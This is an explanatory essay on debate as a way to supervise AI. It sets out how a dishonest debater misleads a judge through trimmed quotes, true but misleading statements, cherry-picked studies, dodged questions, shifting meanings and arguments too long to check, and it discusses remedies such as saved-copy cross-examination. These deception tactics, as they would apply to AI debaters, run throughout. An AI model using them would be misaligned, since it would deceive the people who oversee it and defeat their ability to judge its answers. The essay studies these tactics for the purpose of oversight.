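The judge of "Muck Man" used those position numbers to recover what the consultant had trimmed. After reading the fragment about the advantages of changeling bodies, the judge asked for everything between positions 844 and 866. The consultant supplied 846 to 852, on the misfortune of the planetary development companies, and 860 to 865, "High pay lured few." The judge's probability for the correct answer rose from 35% to 60%. The judge noticed the gap and demanded the missing words, which were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The probability then rose to 90%.

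This worked because a liar asked for numbered text has almost no choice about what to provide, while one asked for evidence for the other side can still choose. Michael and colleagues list the lessons that participants drew from comparing strategies. A dishonest consultant asked for opposing evidence can say the story contains none, or can appear to comply. Participants advised judges to ask for quotes to be extended by position, to ask for evidence that disproves the other answer, and to give the consultant their own version of the opposing account, which the consultant would then have to find something against.

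Some of the advice was weaker. One tip was to request blocks of text from the beginning and end of the story. The "Cool War" judge did this in rounds seven and eight, to almost no effect. Another tip was to sample passages at random, but at 500 certified characters per round, even eleven rounds would reveal only about a fifth of an average story. One request to continue the arrest quote would have been far better, and the consultant had offered to certify more of it. When an adviser presents a passage as the other side's best evidence, the text just after it is a good place to look for an omission.

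Requests for more text also take time. "Muck Man" took nine rounds, and the judge succeeded only by reconstructing a paragraph a few words at a time. That is feasible with a short story, but with thousands of documents the judge would first have to guess which one the liar had trimmed.

### Answering a question with a different truth

Clipping a quotation is one way to palter, which means to mislead with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying and from lying by omission, using the example of a used car that twice failed to start. If a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, a seller who says "never" is lying, and one who truthfully replies that it started last week at five degrees below zero is paltering. A seller lies by omission by not correcting a buyer who assumes aloud that the car is sound. A seller can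 therefore palter even when asked directly, but can lie by omission only if the buyer doesn't ask.

Rogers and colleagues tested misleading true statements in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyers were research assistants who secretly planned commercial development. Each student asked directly about commercial development and heard the truth, a lie, or a true but misleading reply that began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

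| Buyer's reply | Sellers who realized the plan was commercial | Average lowest price the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant, and before learning the truth the sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. However, the students already knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and Rogers and colleagues did not include a buyer who said nothing, so the palter may have left an existing belief in place more than it created a new one. The students also had no warning that the buyer might mislead them, whereas a judge in a debate knows that one side is defending a false answer. A forewarned judge would probably do better than the 8% figure suggests.

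Many people find paltering more acceptable than lying. In another experiment, when the alternative was telling the truth, 71% of participants chose to palter but only 55% chose to lie, even though lying was more likely to make the sale. In a group of executives, 52% admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations, but this figure should be treated with some caution. It comes from the only study in the paper for which three of the authors say their co-author Francesca Gino helped collect the data, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project that traces the data behind her papers. Other researchers have alleged that several of her other papers contain fabricated data, which she denies. The same three authors say she did not collect the data for the land negotiation.

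In ordinary life, the risks of paltering discourage it. When Rogers and colleagues had pairs of participants negotiate online, buyers told to palter made 16% more profit on completed deals, but 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, against 2% for buyers told to be honest. The profit advantage disappeared once failed deals were counted. Sellers who learned of the deception also rated the buyer as much less honest. These deterrents are weaker in a debate. A judge who wants an answer can't switch to another partner, and the New York participants didn't learn whom they had faced until they had filled in their feedback forms.

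### Why a misleading truth is not perjury

American law treats a witness's misleading but true answer differently from a lie. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified in 1966 about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was also true, but Bronston himself had kept an account in Geneva for nearly five years, and more than $180,000 had passed through it.

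A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and an appeals court agreed that a half-truth given in place of a proper answer could amount to a lie. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The perjury statute punishes a witness for stating something the witness does not believe, and Bronston believed everything he stated. The Court accepted that his answer might have been "shrewdly calculated to evade", but held that the lawyer should have noticed that it didn't fit the question and could have settled the matter by asking another question.

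The opinion also explains that such answers mislead because the listener assumes a competent witness has some reason for mentioning the company's account. The most natural reason is that Bronston has no personal account to report, so the listener infers a denial that he never made. The listener is relying on the assumption of cooperation that Grice described.

The Court's remedy makes sense when the words of the answer reveal the evasion. The lawyer asked about Bronston and got an answer about his company, so anyone reading the transcript can see the mismatch without knowing about Geneva. The "Cool War" judge had a harder task, because they had asked for evidence on the other side and received some, and an arrest report that stops early looks much like a complete one. The Court distinguished Bronston's answer from that of a witness who says he entered a store five times when he entered it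 fifty. Such an answer gives the questioner no warning, and the Court doubted that it was even technically true.

In a footnote, the Court contrasted perjury with fraud, where the law is much harsher on false impressions built from true statements. A fraudster chooses and arranges the facts, whereas the lawyer largely controls what a witness reveals in cross-examination. By that reasoning, debaters are closer to fraudsters than to witnesses, because they write their own speeches and choose their own quotes. A protocol that penalizes only false statements would hold debaters to perjury's lenient standard without the close questioning that justifies it.

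Amy Howe's *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges* describes a 2025 case about Patrick Daley Thompson, who took three loans totaling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. He told the people collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a federal law against false statements to bank regulators does not cover statements that are misleading but true. It left the lower courts to decide whether his statement was false, and said that context matters to that question. So how much a liar can achieve with true statements depends partly on how much of the surrounding conversation the judge counts as part of the claim.

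### The courts' rule against partial quotation

Courts have a more direct remedy when someone reads out only part of a document. Suppose a suspect told the police that he once owned the murder weapon but sold it months before the killing, and the prosecutor reads the jury only the first half. Under the rule of completeness, the defense can insist that the jury hear the rest. Under the federal version, the U.S. Code's *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Statements*, when one party introduces any part of a statement, the opponent can insist on adding other parts or separate statements that the court should, in fairness, hear with it.

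Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement from outside the courtroom that a party uses to prove that its content is true. Until recently, some judges therefore refused to admit the missing half of a statement, even after the other side had used the first half to mislead. Other judges disagreed, and a committee explanation in a meeting packet from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) describes rulings that a party who misleads with part of a statement forfeits the right to object to the rest. According to John Marshall Law School (2023), an amendment to the rule settled the conflict in December 2023. A hearsay objection no longer keeps out the missing half, and the rule covers unrecorded speech as well as documents.

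The timing is the most useful feature for a debate, because the opponent can demand the missing text before the false impression settles and doesn't have to rely on the cooperation of whoever made the cut. The New York rules gave debaters no such right. An honest debater had to use some of their own 250 characters to repair a clipped quote, and the judge had to ask for the rest without knowing whether it would be provided. Clipping would have been much less attractive if either side could extend the other's quotes without using up its own allowance. That rule would need a limit to stop a liar from overwhelming the judge with context, and the courts' test of fairness provides one.

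Rule 106 still helps only if the opposing lawyer knows, or at least suspects, that part of the statement was left out. It also can't be used when a lawyer never mentions the suspect's statement, because the other side then has nothing to complete.

### Choosing among genuine studies

Liars can mislead by choosing which scientific studies to share, and even quoting each study in full doesn't expose the selection. As evidence linking smoking to lung cancer accumulated in the 1950s, American tobacco companies circulated research that seemed to point the other way, as part of a larger campaign to create doubt. Some of this research came from independent scientists who had reported their results honestly. Because results vary by chance, the companies could pass on the ones that suited them without altering a word.

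James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modeled the selective sharing of true results in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their model, an established treatment works half of the time, and a new one works either slightly more or slightly less often. Scientists test the new treatment, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Policymakers run no tests but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results in which the new treatment did worse than the old one. In the simulations, the scientists could converge on the truth while the policymakers became confident of the opposite, even though every result was real and the policymakers updated correctly on what they saw.

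Suppose the new treatment really works for 60% of patients, and each study has ten patients. The probability that fewer than five of them benefit is

P(X ≤ 4) = Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.17

Out of 100 such studies, about 17 will therefore make the treatment look worse than the old one. In those 17, only about 36% of patients benefit on average. A propagandist can quote all 17 in full, including their methods and data, and the judge will find nothing wrong with them.

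The effect on a judge can be large. Suppose the judge thinks success rates of 60% and 40% are equally likely, and the correct rate is 60%. A study in which k of ten patients benefit multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by (0.6/0.4)²ᵏ⁻¹⁰. If k is 4, the odds fall to 44% of what they were. After three such studies, the judge would put the probability of the correct rate at only 8%.

The judge mistakenly treats selected studies as a random sample. If the judge knew that there had been 100 studies and that the propagandist had shared every unfavorable one, the same 17 studies would support the treatment, because with a success rate of 40%, about 63 of the 100 should have been unfavorable. The most important missing fact is therefore the total number of studies, which no individual study contains. This is one reason medical journals ask researchers to register trials before starting them.

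Larger studies also give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. In a study of 100 patients, the chance that fewer than half benefit is below 2%. If researchers divide 1,000 patients into ten studies of this size, there is only about a one-in-six chance that even one result will be misleading. If they divided the same patients into 100 studies of ten, about 17 results would be misleading.

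An opponent helps less here than in "The Cool War", where an honest debater can quote Pashkov's planted invoice, which changes the meaning of the sale. No single favorable study changes the meaning of an unfavorable one in that way. If the rules let each debater cite three studies, the judge may see three on each side and conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced. The honest debater would do better to cite the total, but the judge then has to trust that figure or have an independent way to check it.

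### When the opponent doesn't know what is missing

Both New York debaters could read the whole story, so the honest one could always find what the liar had left out, though they didn't always use it. The experiment did not test what happens when the honest debater has never seen the evidence.

Outside the laboratory, one side often holds evidence that the other doesn't know exists. A company may have run a trial that it never published, or a party to a lawsuit may have an undisclosed letter. Courts therefore make the parties exchange documents before trial, and since 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court has required prosecutors to give the defense evidence that favors the accused. But both rules rely on whoever holds the evidence to search for it and hand it over.

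Michael and colleagues suggest that debates between AI systems could avoid unequal access to information by using identical models on both sides. This would help if the relevant knowledge is already in the model, but one copy could still find a document during its own research and withhold it, unless the rules gave the other copy everything the first had read.

An uninformed opponent may even make the judge easier to fool. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges need fewer quotations in a debate because a claim becomes more credible when the other side can't refute it. The "Cool War" judge took the dishonest debater's failure to contest the planted invoice as a reason to believe the honest one. That inference was sound because both debaters had read the story. But an honest debater who doesn't know about the missing evidence will also leave the liar's claim uncontested, and the judge may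 then believe it more firmly than if the liar had argued alone.

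## How do liars avoid being pinned down?

An honest debater who knows all the evidence still has to get the liar to say something definite enough to refute. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI, neither side had a document to hide, but the dishonest debaters still avoided committing themselves in several ways.

### Evasion in the physics debates

In the melting-ice puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside it floats in water, and the water level stays the same when the ice melts. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, the ice melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the level would also stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater would have conceded most of the case by simply answering yes, because a bubble is an extreme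 kind of uneven density.

The dishonest debater asked, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and suggested one possible meaning. The debater then wrote, "Also, Q for you", and asked for an explanation of a different point. According to Barnes and colleagues, the debater feigned confusion to stall and asked the new question to take control of the discussion.

Dishonest debaters also ignored questions or complained that a question was too vague to answer. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had received a reply, and both sides often ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

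A liar can also gain an advantage by choosing how to frame the problem. In many of the dishonest arguments, the debater broke the puzzle into the wrong parts and then made claims about those parts that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then had to spend the debate attacking that account. Barnes and colleagues thought honest debaters did worse this way than when they presented an argument of their own.

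Paying closer attention may not be enough for a judge to pin down a liar. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that when two physicists discuss a problem the judge doesn't understand, and each claims to see a flaw in the other's argument, the judge can't know which flaw to ask about.

### Do listeners notice a dodged question?

Listeners often miss even a crude dodge. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute video of a staged political debate. In some versions, the moderator asked one speaker about health care, and in others about illegal drug use. The speaker always gave the same answer, about the need for universal health care. Viewers then picked the question he had been asked from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

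Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% could identify the question when the speaker answered it, but only 39% could when he dodged it. After a dodge, the share was 25%, no better than chance, among viewers told to think about how much they liked the speakers, and 69% among those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions. Rogers and Norton conclude that people normally listen to form an impression of the speaker and assume that the answer will be relevant.

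Their other experiments show what a speaker risks by dodging a question. In one, 243 people listened to a recording and rated the speaker on a six-point scale for trust, honesty and similar qualities. He scored 3.46 when he answered a question about health care and 3.28 when he dodged one about drugs, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when he dodged a question about the War on Terror, most listeners remembered the question, and his rating fell to 2.75. In another experiment, viewers rated a speaker who smoothly answered the wrong question (3.24) above one who stumbled through an answer to the right one (2.78).

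When Rogers and Norton kept the question on the screen during the answer, the share of viewers who could identify a dodged question rose from 39% to 88%. They warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might make dodging easier, because an answer could match the caption without addressing the question.

These experiments measured whether viewers remembered the question, which isn't quite the same as noticing a dodge. The viewers also had little reason to care about the answer, whereas a debate judge has to choose between two answers. In a written debate, the question is also already on the screen. That should make it hard to answer a question about drugs with a speech about health care, but it does little against the reply in the iceberg debate, where the debater stayed on the topic and only asked for a clarification.

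Bitterly and Schweitzer call this kind of reply deflection, and tested it in the eight experiments of *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020). In one, described in *How to Respond to Questions in Negotiation* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, participants read about an art dealer who asked a buyer, "Are you familiar with Jim Brine, the artist?" The buyer had a reason to hide that he already owned a Brine, because owning one made another more valuable to him. In one version he replied, "Didn't he pass away recently?" Participants trusted and liked this buyer more than one who declined to answer. Lies, misleading truths and dodges at first worked better than deflection, but deflection did better once participants learned that the buyer had hidden something. People tend to take a question as a sign of curiosity, so a debater who answers with one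 loses little trust even if the judge later works out why.

### Evasive witnesses and confused ones

Courts deal with evasion through cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer questions a witness. In the Bronston case, the U.S. Supreme Court left it to the questioner to "pin the witness down". But the Court also noted that even the most earnest witnesses often give answers that don't quite fit the question, because they are nervous or because they misunderstand the question or read too much into it. An evasive answer is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

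In a famous example of evasion, a prosecutor asked the baseball player Barry Bonds before a grand jury about his former trainer and syringes, and Bonds talked about friendship, fishing and growing up as "a celebrity child". A jury convicted him of obstructing justice, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the conviction in *United States v. Bonds* (2015) because prosecutors had not shown that the rambling statement was material (capable of affecting the investigation).

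Before that reversal, Rogers and Norton suggested in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial lawyers, that lawyers write the key question on a board while the witness answers. Lawyers had told them that they often avoid repeating a question for fear of seeming to bully the witness, and writing it on a board would spare them from having to repeat it. Charli Morris, a trial consultant, replied that many apparent dodges are proper responses to unfair questions. In one case, a lawyer was trying to blame a father for injuries that another man had inflicted on his child. The lawyer asked the father, a former college basketball player, to agree that life, like a basketball game, can't be replayed. He answered, "We can't compare this to a basketball game." Morris thought that asking the question hurt the lawyer.

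The objection applies equally to debates. An honest debater sometimes has to say that a question rests on a mistake. If the judge penalizes every refusal to answer, a liar can exploit this by asking loaded questions.

Experiments suggest that cross-examination can make witnesses less accurate. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), a trainee barrister cross-examined people who, about four weeks earlier, had watched a video of a crime. The barrister knew that changes to four of their answers would help a fictitious client, and 73% of the witnesses changed at least one of those answers. They altered correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and overall accuracy fell by 26%. Double negatives ("Is it not right that the door was not blue?") can also make witnesses less accurate. Leading questions, which suggest their own answer, sometimes reduce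 accuracy and sometimes improve it.

It is also unclear how much jurors learn from watching cross-examination. In *Does cross-examination help jurors detect deception?*, Greathouse (2009) noted that the legal system trusts it to help them do so, but that nobody had yet tested whether it does. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a study of weak evidence rather than lies. In a simulated trial, researchers varied the scientific quality of an intelligence test and whether the lawyer's questions addressed that quality. Questions that addressed the test's quality did not help the 192 mock jurors evaluate the evidence.

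### Confining the dispute to one claim

Barnes and colleagues tried to prevent evasion by changing the rules of the debate. In their structured version, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can set the terms for the other. Each supports an answer with two to four short claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then objects to the other's argument. The debater who receives an objection must either concede it, which makes it part of the argument, or challenge it.

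The next round is only about one of the challenged objections. Both debaters again give two to four supporting claims, object, and pick a dispute to pursue. This is recursion, applying the same procedure to smaller and smaller parts of the problem. It ends when nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches a maximum depth, and whoever wins the last, narrow dispute wins the whole debate. A liar who loses that dispute can no longer recover by returning to a stronger point.

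This requires the judge to trust many claims that were never debated. As Barnes told Filan, a single transcript isn't supposed to convince anyone. It supports the answer only if the debaters would have exposed any serious flaw elsewhere, so that the judge can take the unchallenged claims as true. Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, though they were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning may sensibly concede a bad objection that they would defeat only 80% of the time.

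The judge also has to assume that one of the debaters is completely honest. This assumption is harmless if the only aim is to make complete honesty the winning strategy, but Barnes and colleagues worried about its effect in training, where a model learning to debate will at first be only partly honest. If judges reward complete honesty but not small improvements towards it, the model may never learn the honest strategy.

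### When every claim is true

Recursion on a single claim can fail because a misleading argument may contain no false claim. Suppose a liar argues that the water level in the iceberg puzzle rises because the bubble helps hold the ice up and the ice will sit lower once the air gets out. Both claims can be true. They suggest that the ice then pushes more water aside, but the liar hasn't said so, and an honest debater who must attack a stated claim has no false one to attack.

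Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. They call this a meta-debate. The honest debater can choose this question as the next one to debate and argue that ice can sit lower without raising the water level. For similar reasons, Barnes and Christiano had debaters argue about which of two answers is better rather than whether a claim is true. Philosophers still disagree about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or meaningless when France has no king, and a liar could waste a whole debate on such a point.

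The added question closes the gap in the rules, but it is harder for the judge to answer than the others. The judge needs only a little physics to check one claim about ice, but may lack the understanding needed to decide whether several claims support a conclusion. The liar can ask for a meta-debate too, and insist that the honest debater's true claims don't support the correct answer.

### Making repetition expensive

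If a debater is picked at random to choose each dispute, a liar can return to the same question every time they are picked, and the debate may never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about liars forcing draws as about liars winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless for supervision.

Barnes and Christiano's solution was to require debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose the next dispute. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is selected at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

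Suppose a debater gains 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each choice. An honest debater who can halve the disputed part of the argument each time needs only 20 choices to find one false step among a million, since 2²⁰ is about a million. They lose 40 points on the choices and gain 100 for winning, so they come out 60 ahead. A liar facing a sound argument can also make 20 choices, but will never reach a false step that wins the points back. The scoring favors whoever knows where the mistake is, so the judge doesn't have to know.

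For the same reason, the rule fails when the honest debater knows that the liar's argument is wrong but can't tell where. Someone who has to guess which half contains the mistake will pay repeatedly and probably miss it, so the rule offers no protection against arguments too large for either side to check. The price also has to be set correctly, because too low a price lets the liar repeat the same point many times, and too high a price keeps an honest debater from following a long argument to its flaw.

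### How a claim can change its meaning

Structured rounds exposed a tactic that is harder to stop. When debaters had to break an argument into short pieces, each piece lost the context that would have shown what it meant, and a liar could supply whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes and colleagues describe the basic pattern as an argument with two steps:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

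The liar argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X is ambiguous. On one reading it is true but doesn't imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes that X is true, the liar defends the first reading. If the honest debater disputes that X implies Y, the liar switches to the second. Each defense is sound, but the argument fails because no single reading makes both steps true.

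In the iceberg debates, one debater argued that the water spills over because the iceberg settles deeper once the air has escaped, and so displaces more water. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over". An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside, but "the iceberg" might or might not include the air.

For example, an iceberg could be made of 1,000 cm³ of ice weighing 900 grams, with a 200 cm³ air pocket near the bottom. It would float with 900 cm³ below the waterline, because that volume of water also weighs 900 grams. Suppose the ice then cracks, the air bubbles out, and water fills the pocket.

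| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ |
| Air | 200 cm³ | 0 |
| Total displacement | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases from 700 to 900 cm³, but the water level doesn't change. If the term includes the air, an increase in displacement would raise the water, but displacement doesn't increase. The liar uses the first row of the table to defend the claim about displacement, and the principle that applies to the last row to defend the claim about spilling.

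This switch doesn't take much planning, because ordinary words often have more than one meaning. Barnes and colleagues point out that "displacement" could also refer to the air the iceberg pushes aside, and that even "weight" has two meanings here, since the surrounding air holds the iceberg up very slightly. They considered volume and displacement fairly easy for a judge to understand, and expected worse trouble with unfamiliar concepts.

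The tactic resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named after a type of medieval castle. People lived in the bailey, a pleasant but poorly defended courtyard, and retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, when someone attacked. Similarly, the speaker advances a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under criticism, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. A careful audience can catch this by comparing what the speaker said at different times. In a structured debate, though, the honest debater can pursue only one of the two steps, so the judge sees only one of the readings in the final round.

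The honest debater can try to explain that the liar has switched meanings, but must fit both readings and the role of each into a few hundred characters. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. The judge also can't rule against everyone who speaks ambiguously, since an honest debater with 250 characters will inevitably be ambiguous too. Asking the liar what they meant is enough when there are only two possible readings, but when an idea takes more text to define than the judge has time to read, some ambiguity will remain however many questions the judge asks.

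### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues proposed a remedy that is possible only with AI debaters. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it writes something, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the debate after that point, so it can't choose the reading that has since become convenient. Police use the same principle when they question two suspects separately.

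Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but there would have been far too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, came up with the idea of asking someone who lacked the later information.

In the simplest example, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime left. The honest debater asks a copy of the liar what "between" means, then attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false.

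In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or of the ice alone.

- If the copy says ice alone, the honest debater accepts that this volume increases and attacks the next step, since more ice below the waterline doesn't mean more displacement in total.
- If the copy says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more. The air doesn't sink lower, it escapes, and the total stays the same.
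- If the copy says that neither description fits, the honest debater can rephrase the question, and if the copy still won't answer, show the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion.

The liar could instead answer at random, but the rules let the honest debater ask the copy the same question about ten times and choose which answers to show. If the copy picks each reading half the time, the chance that all ten answers agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so the judge will almost certainly see a contradiction. A copy that gives one reading 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of giving it all ten times, but it has then more or less committed to that reading.

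This questioning happens outside the main debate. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote, each with a question and an answer of up to 200 characters, so it takes little of the judge's time. The weak point is that the copy can refuse to be specific. Barnes and colleagues argue that a liar who won't say whether a claim is true can't then rely on that claim, because the opponent would quote the refusal. But they thought any strategy that did defeat the method would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

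### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also proved that, in theory, copy cross-examination greatly increases what debate can settle. Ordinary debate can only settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. This is because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could work out who should win by trying every possible debate in turn. With saved copies, debate can settle problems in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, too long to fit in any transcript.

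Ordinary debate gets stuck when a liar uses the iceberg trick on a very large calculation. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰), and the computer's memory at each step holds more than the judge could ever read. The liar describes the start, the middle and the end. If the judge could read a full description of the middle, the honest debater would point to whichever half contained the error, as in the prime-counting debate. But the judge can read only a rough description, and many different exact states fit it. Some of them follow from the start and others lead to the liar's false result. None does both, but the liar doesn't have to choose one until the honest debater has chosen which half to attack.

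A copy saved at the beginning removes that freedom. The honest debater can ask it for any single digit of the memory at any step. The copy has no information about which half is in dispute, so its answers can't depend on that. All the answers it would give make up one complete calculation, though nobody writes it out. Because the result is false, at least one step of that calculation must be wrong. The honest debater halves the disputed part about 100 times until a single step remains, which involves few enough digits for the judge to check. If the liar then changes a digit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the saved copy for the same digit and shows the judge that the answers differ.

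The proof assumes that the honest debater can find the one bad step among 10³⁰ and can predict every answer the copy would give. The second assumption is more reasonable than it sounds, because the debaters would be two copies of the same model. The first requires unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real systems to have that, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever models would find shortcuts through enormous arguments and that debate would let a human check those shortcuts, a hope they later called overly optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, judges can trust only claims in a much smaller class called MA. A claim is in MA if a single expert could write out a complete proof of manageable length that a judge could check with the help of some random choices.

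So the jump from PSPACE to NEXP is weak evidence of what real debates can achieve. The more modest use of copy cross-examination doesn't depend on that jump, because an honest debater doesn't need unusual computing power to find out whether "the iceberg" includes the air.

### Substitutes for a saved copy

Human debaters remember what has happened since they made a statement, so experimenters can only approximate a saved copy. Barnes and colleagues suggested two ways to do this. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about the meaning of an earlier statement can return to the point where the opponent made that statement. The opponent commits to a meaning, and the debate continues from there. This depends on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep going back forever.

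The second way uses teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing the meaning of a statement, the opponent's absent partner returns, reads the debate only up to that statement, and answers the same question as the opponent. The debater's own partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is correct, the debater wins, on the theory that the answers will look different only if the opponent changed the statement's meaning.

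Commenters on the write-up quickly found a way to exploit this. Guessing at random succeeds half the time, so a liar whose chance of persuading the judge had fallen below 50% would do better to challenge an innocent answer. One commenter proposed a simpler rule, under which a team loses if its two members give different answers to a yes-or-no question. But a liar could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would probably disagree.

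Even honest people contradict themselves. In the two experiments in *That's not what you said the first time*, people who repeatedly tried to recall the same list of items gave many inconsistent reports. The inconsistent details were less accurate, and people who were inconsistent more often were also less accurate about the details they reported every time. Inconsistency is therefore a reasonable sign that someone is unreliable, but a poor sign that they are lying. A judge who treated every mismatch between partners as proof of dishonesty would sometimes rule against the truth.

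There is little evidence that copy cross-examination works. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed to help in several practical examples, but they gave no accuracy rates with and without it, and they had not tried the version with teams. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which was mostly people playing the game strategically and changing the rules when something went wrong.

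AI debaters would make real copies possible but might create a different problem. A dishonest model would do best if its copies all gave the same answer and its opponent could not predict it, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move and have no secret way to agree on one. They suspected that such a game has no stable solution, in which case a model trained on it might keep changing its strategy and never settle on honesty.

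## How can a flaw be hidden in a long argument?

A liar who has to make definite claims can still make so many that an opponent who could refute each one runs out of time. An obfuscated argument is harder to deal with because it contains an error that even an expert opponent can't find.

### More claims than anyone can answer

Arguing by volume is usually called the Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, an American creationist who raised so many objections to evolution in public debates that the biologists facing him could answer only a few. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which lists common fallacies, defines it as overwhelming an opponent "with as many arguments as possible, without regard for accuracy or strength".

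Raising many weak objections works because a bad claim is usually quicker to make than to refute. Suppose it takes ten seconds to state a weak objection and a minute to explain what is wrong with it. In five minutes a speaker can raise 30 objections, and an opponent can answer five in the same time. The other 25 don't have to be good, because a judge who can't assess them may still notice that nobody answered them.

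Many speakers in American policy debate, a school and university contest, talk extremely fast because judges usually treat any argument the other team doesn't answer as conceded. In litigation, a party that must hand over documents can bury a damaging one among thousands of irrelevant ones. American federal rules are meant to prevent this by requiring parties either to sort the documents by request or to produce them as they normally keep them.

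Language models can use volume too. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers instructed models to persuade by "Argument Quantity", or giving "numerous shallow but detailed arguments". The instruction included the claim that volume "creates an illusion of credibility", but this is the theory behind the tactic, not evidence that it works.

The simplest defense is a length limit. The New York debaters had too little space for a gallop, and OpenAI's structured rules allowed only a few claims per round and settled the debate on one of them. Such limits help because the liar has to say which claims the answer depends on. In a gallop, the claims are mostly independent, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

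### Answering the technique

The honest side can also describe the liar's technique and leave most of the individual claims unanswered. Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In six online experiments, 1,773 people in Germany and the United States heard or read an interview with a science denier, about vaccination in five of the experiments and climate change in the other. Depending on the group, an advocate for science gave the relevant facts, named the denier's technique, did both, or did not reply.

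In one interview, the denier said that nobody should have to vaccinate until the vaccine was 100% safe. In response, the advocate could describe how closely laboratories monitor the vaccine. They could instead call the demand an "impossible expectation", because no medical treatment, not even aspirin, is completely free of risk.

The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Giving the facts and naming the technique each reduced the damage by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and there was no evidence that doing both worked better. Even with a reply, participants usually ended up less favorable to vaccination than before.

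Naming the technique is practical against a gallop because deniers in different fields rely on the same few techniques, such as citing fake experts or picking out convenient evidence. One prepared reply can therefore cover many claims. But none of the experiments varied the number of claims, so they can't show that the reply still works against thirty of them. They also measured attitudes and intentions rather than whether people chose the correct answer.

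A liar can also accuse an honest debater who gives many good reasons of a Gish gallop, which means overwhelming an opponent with many weak arguments. A judge who can't assess the reasons won't know whether the accusation is fair. It therefore seems safer to refute the two or three most important claims and then point out that the rest are of the same kind.

### An error that neither side can find

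Both of these defenses assume that the honest debater knows what is wrong with the liar's claims. Barnes and Christiano found that a liar can often build an argument that breaks this assumption. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that a few steps must be wrong, but neither knows which ones. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds like a weak objection.

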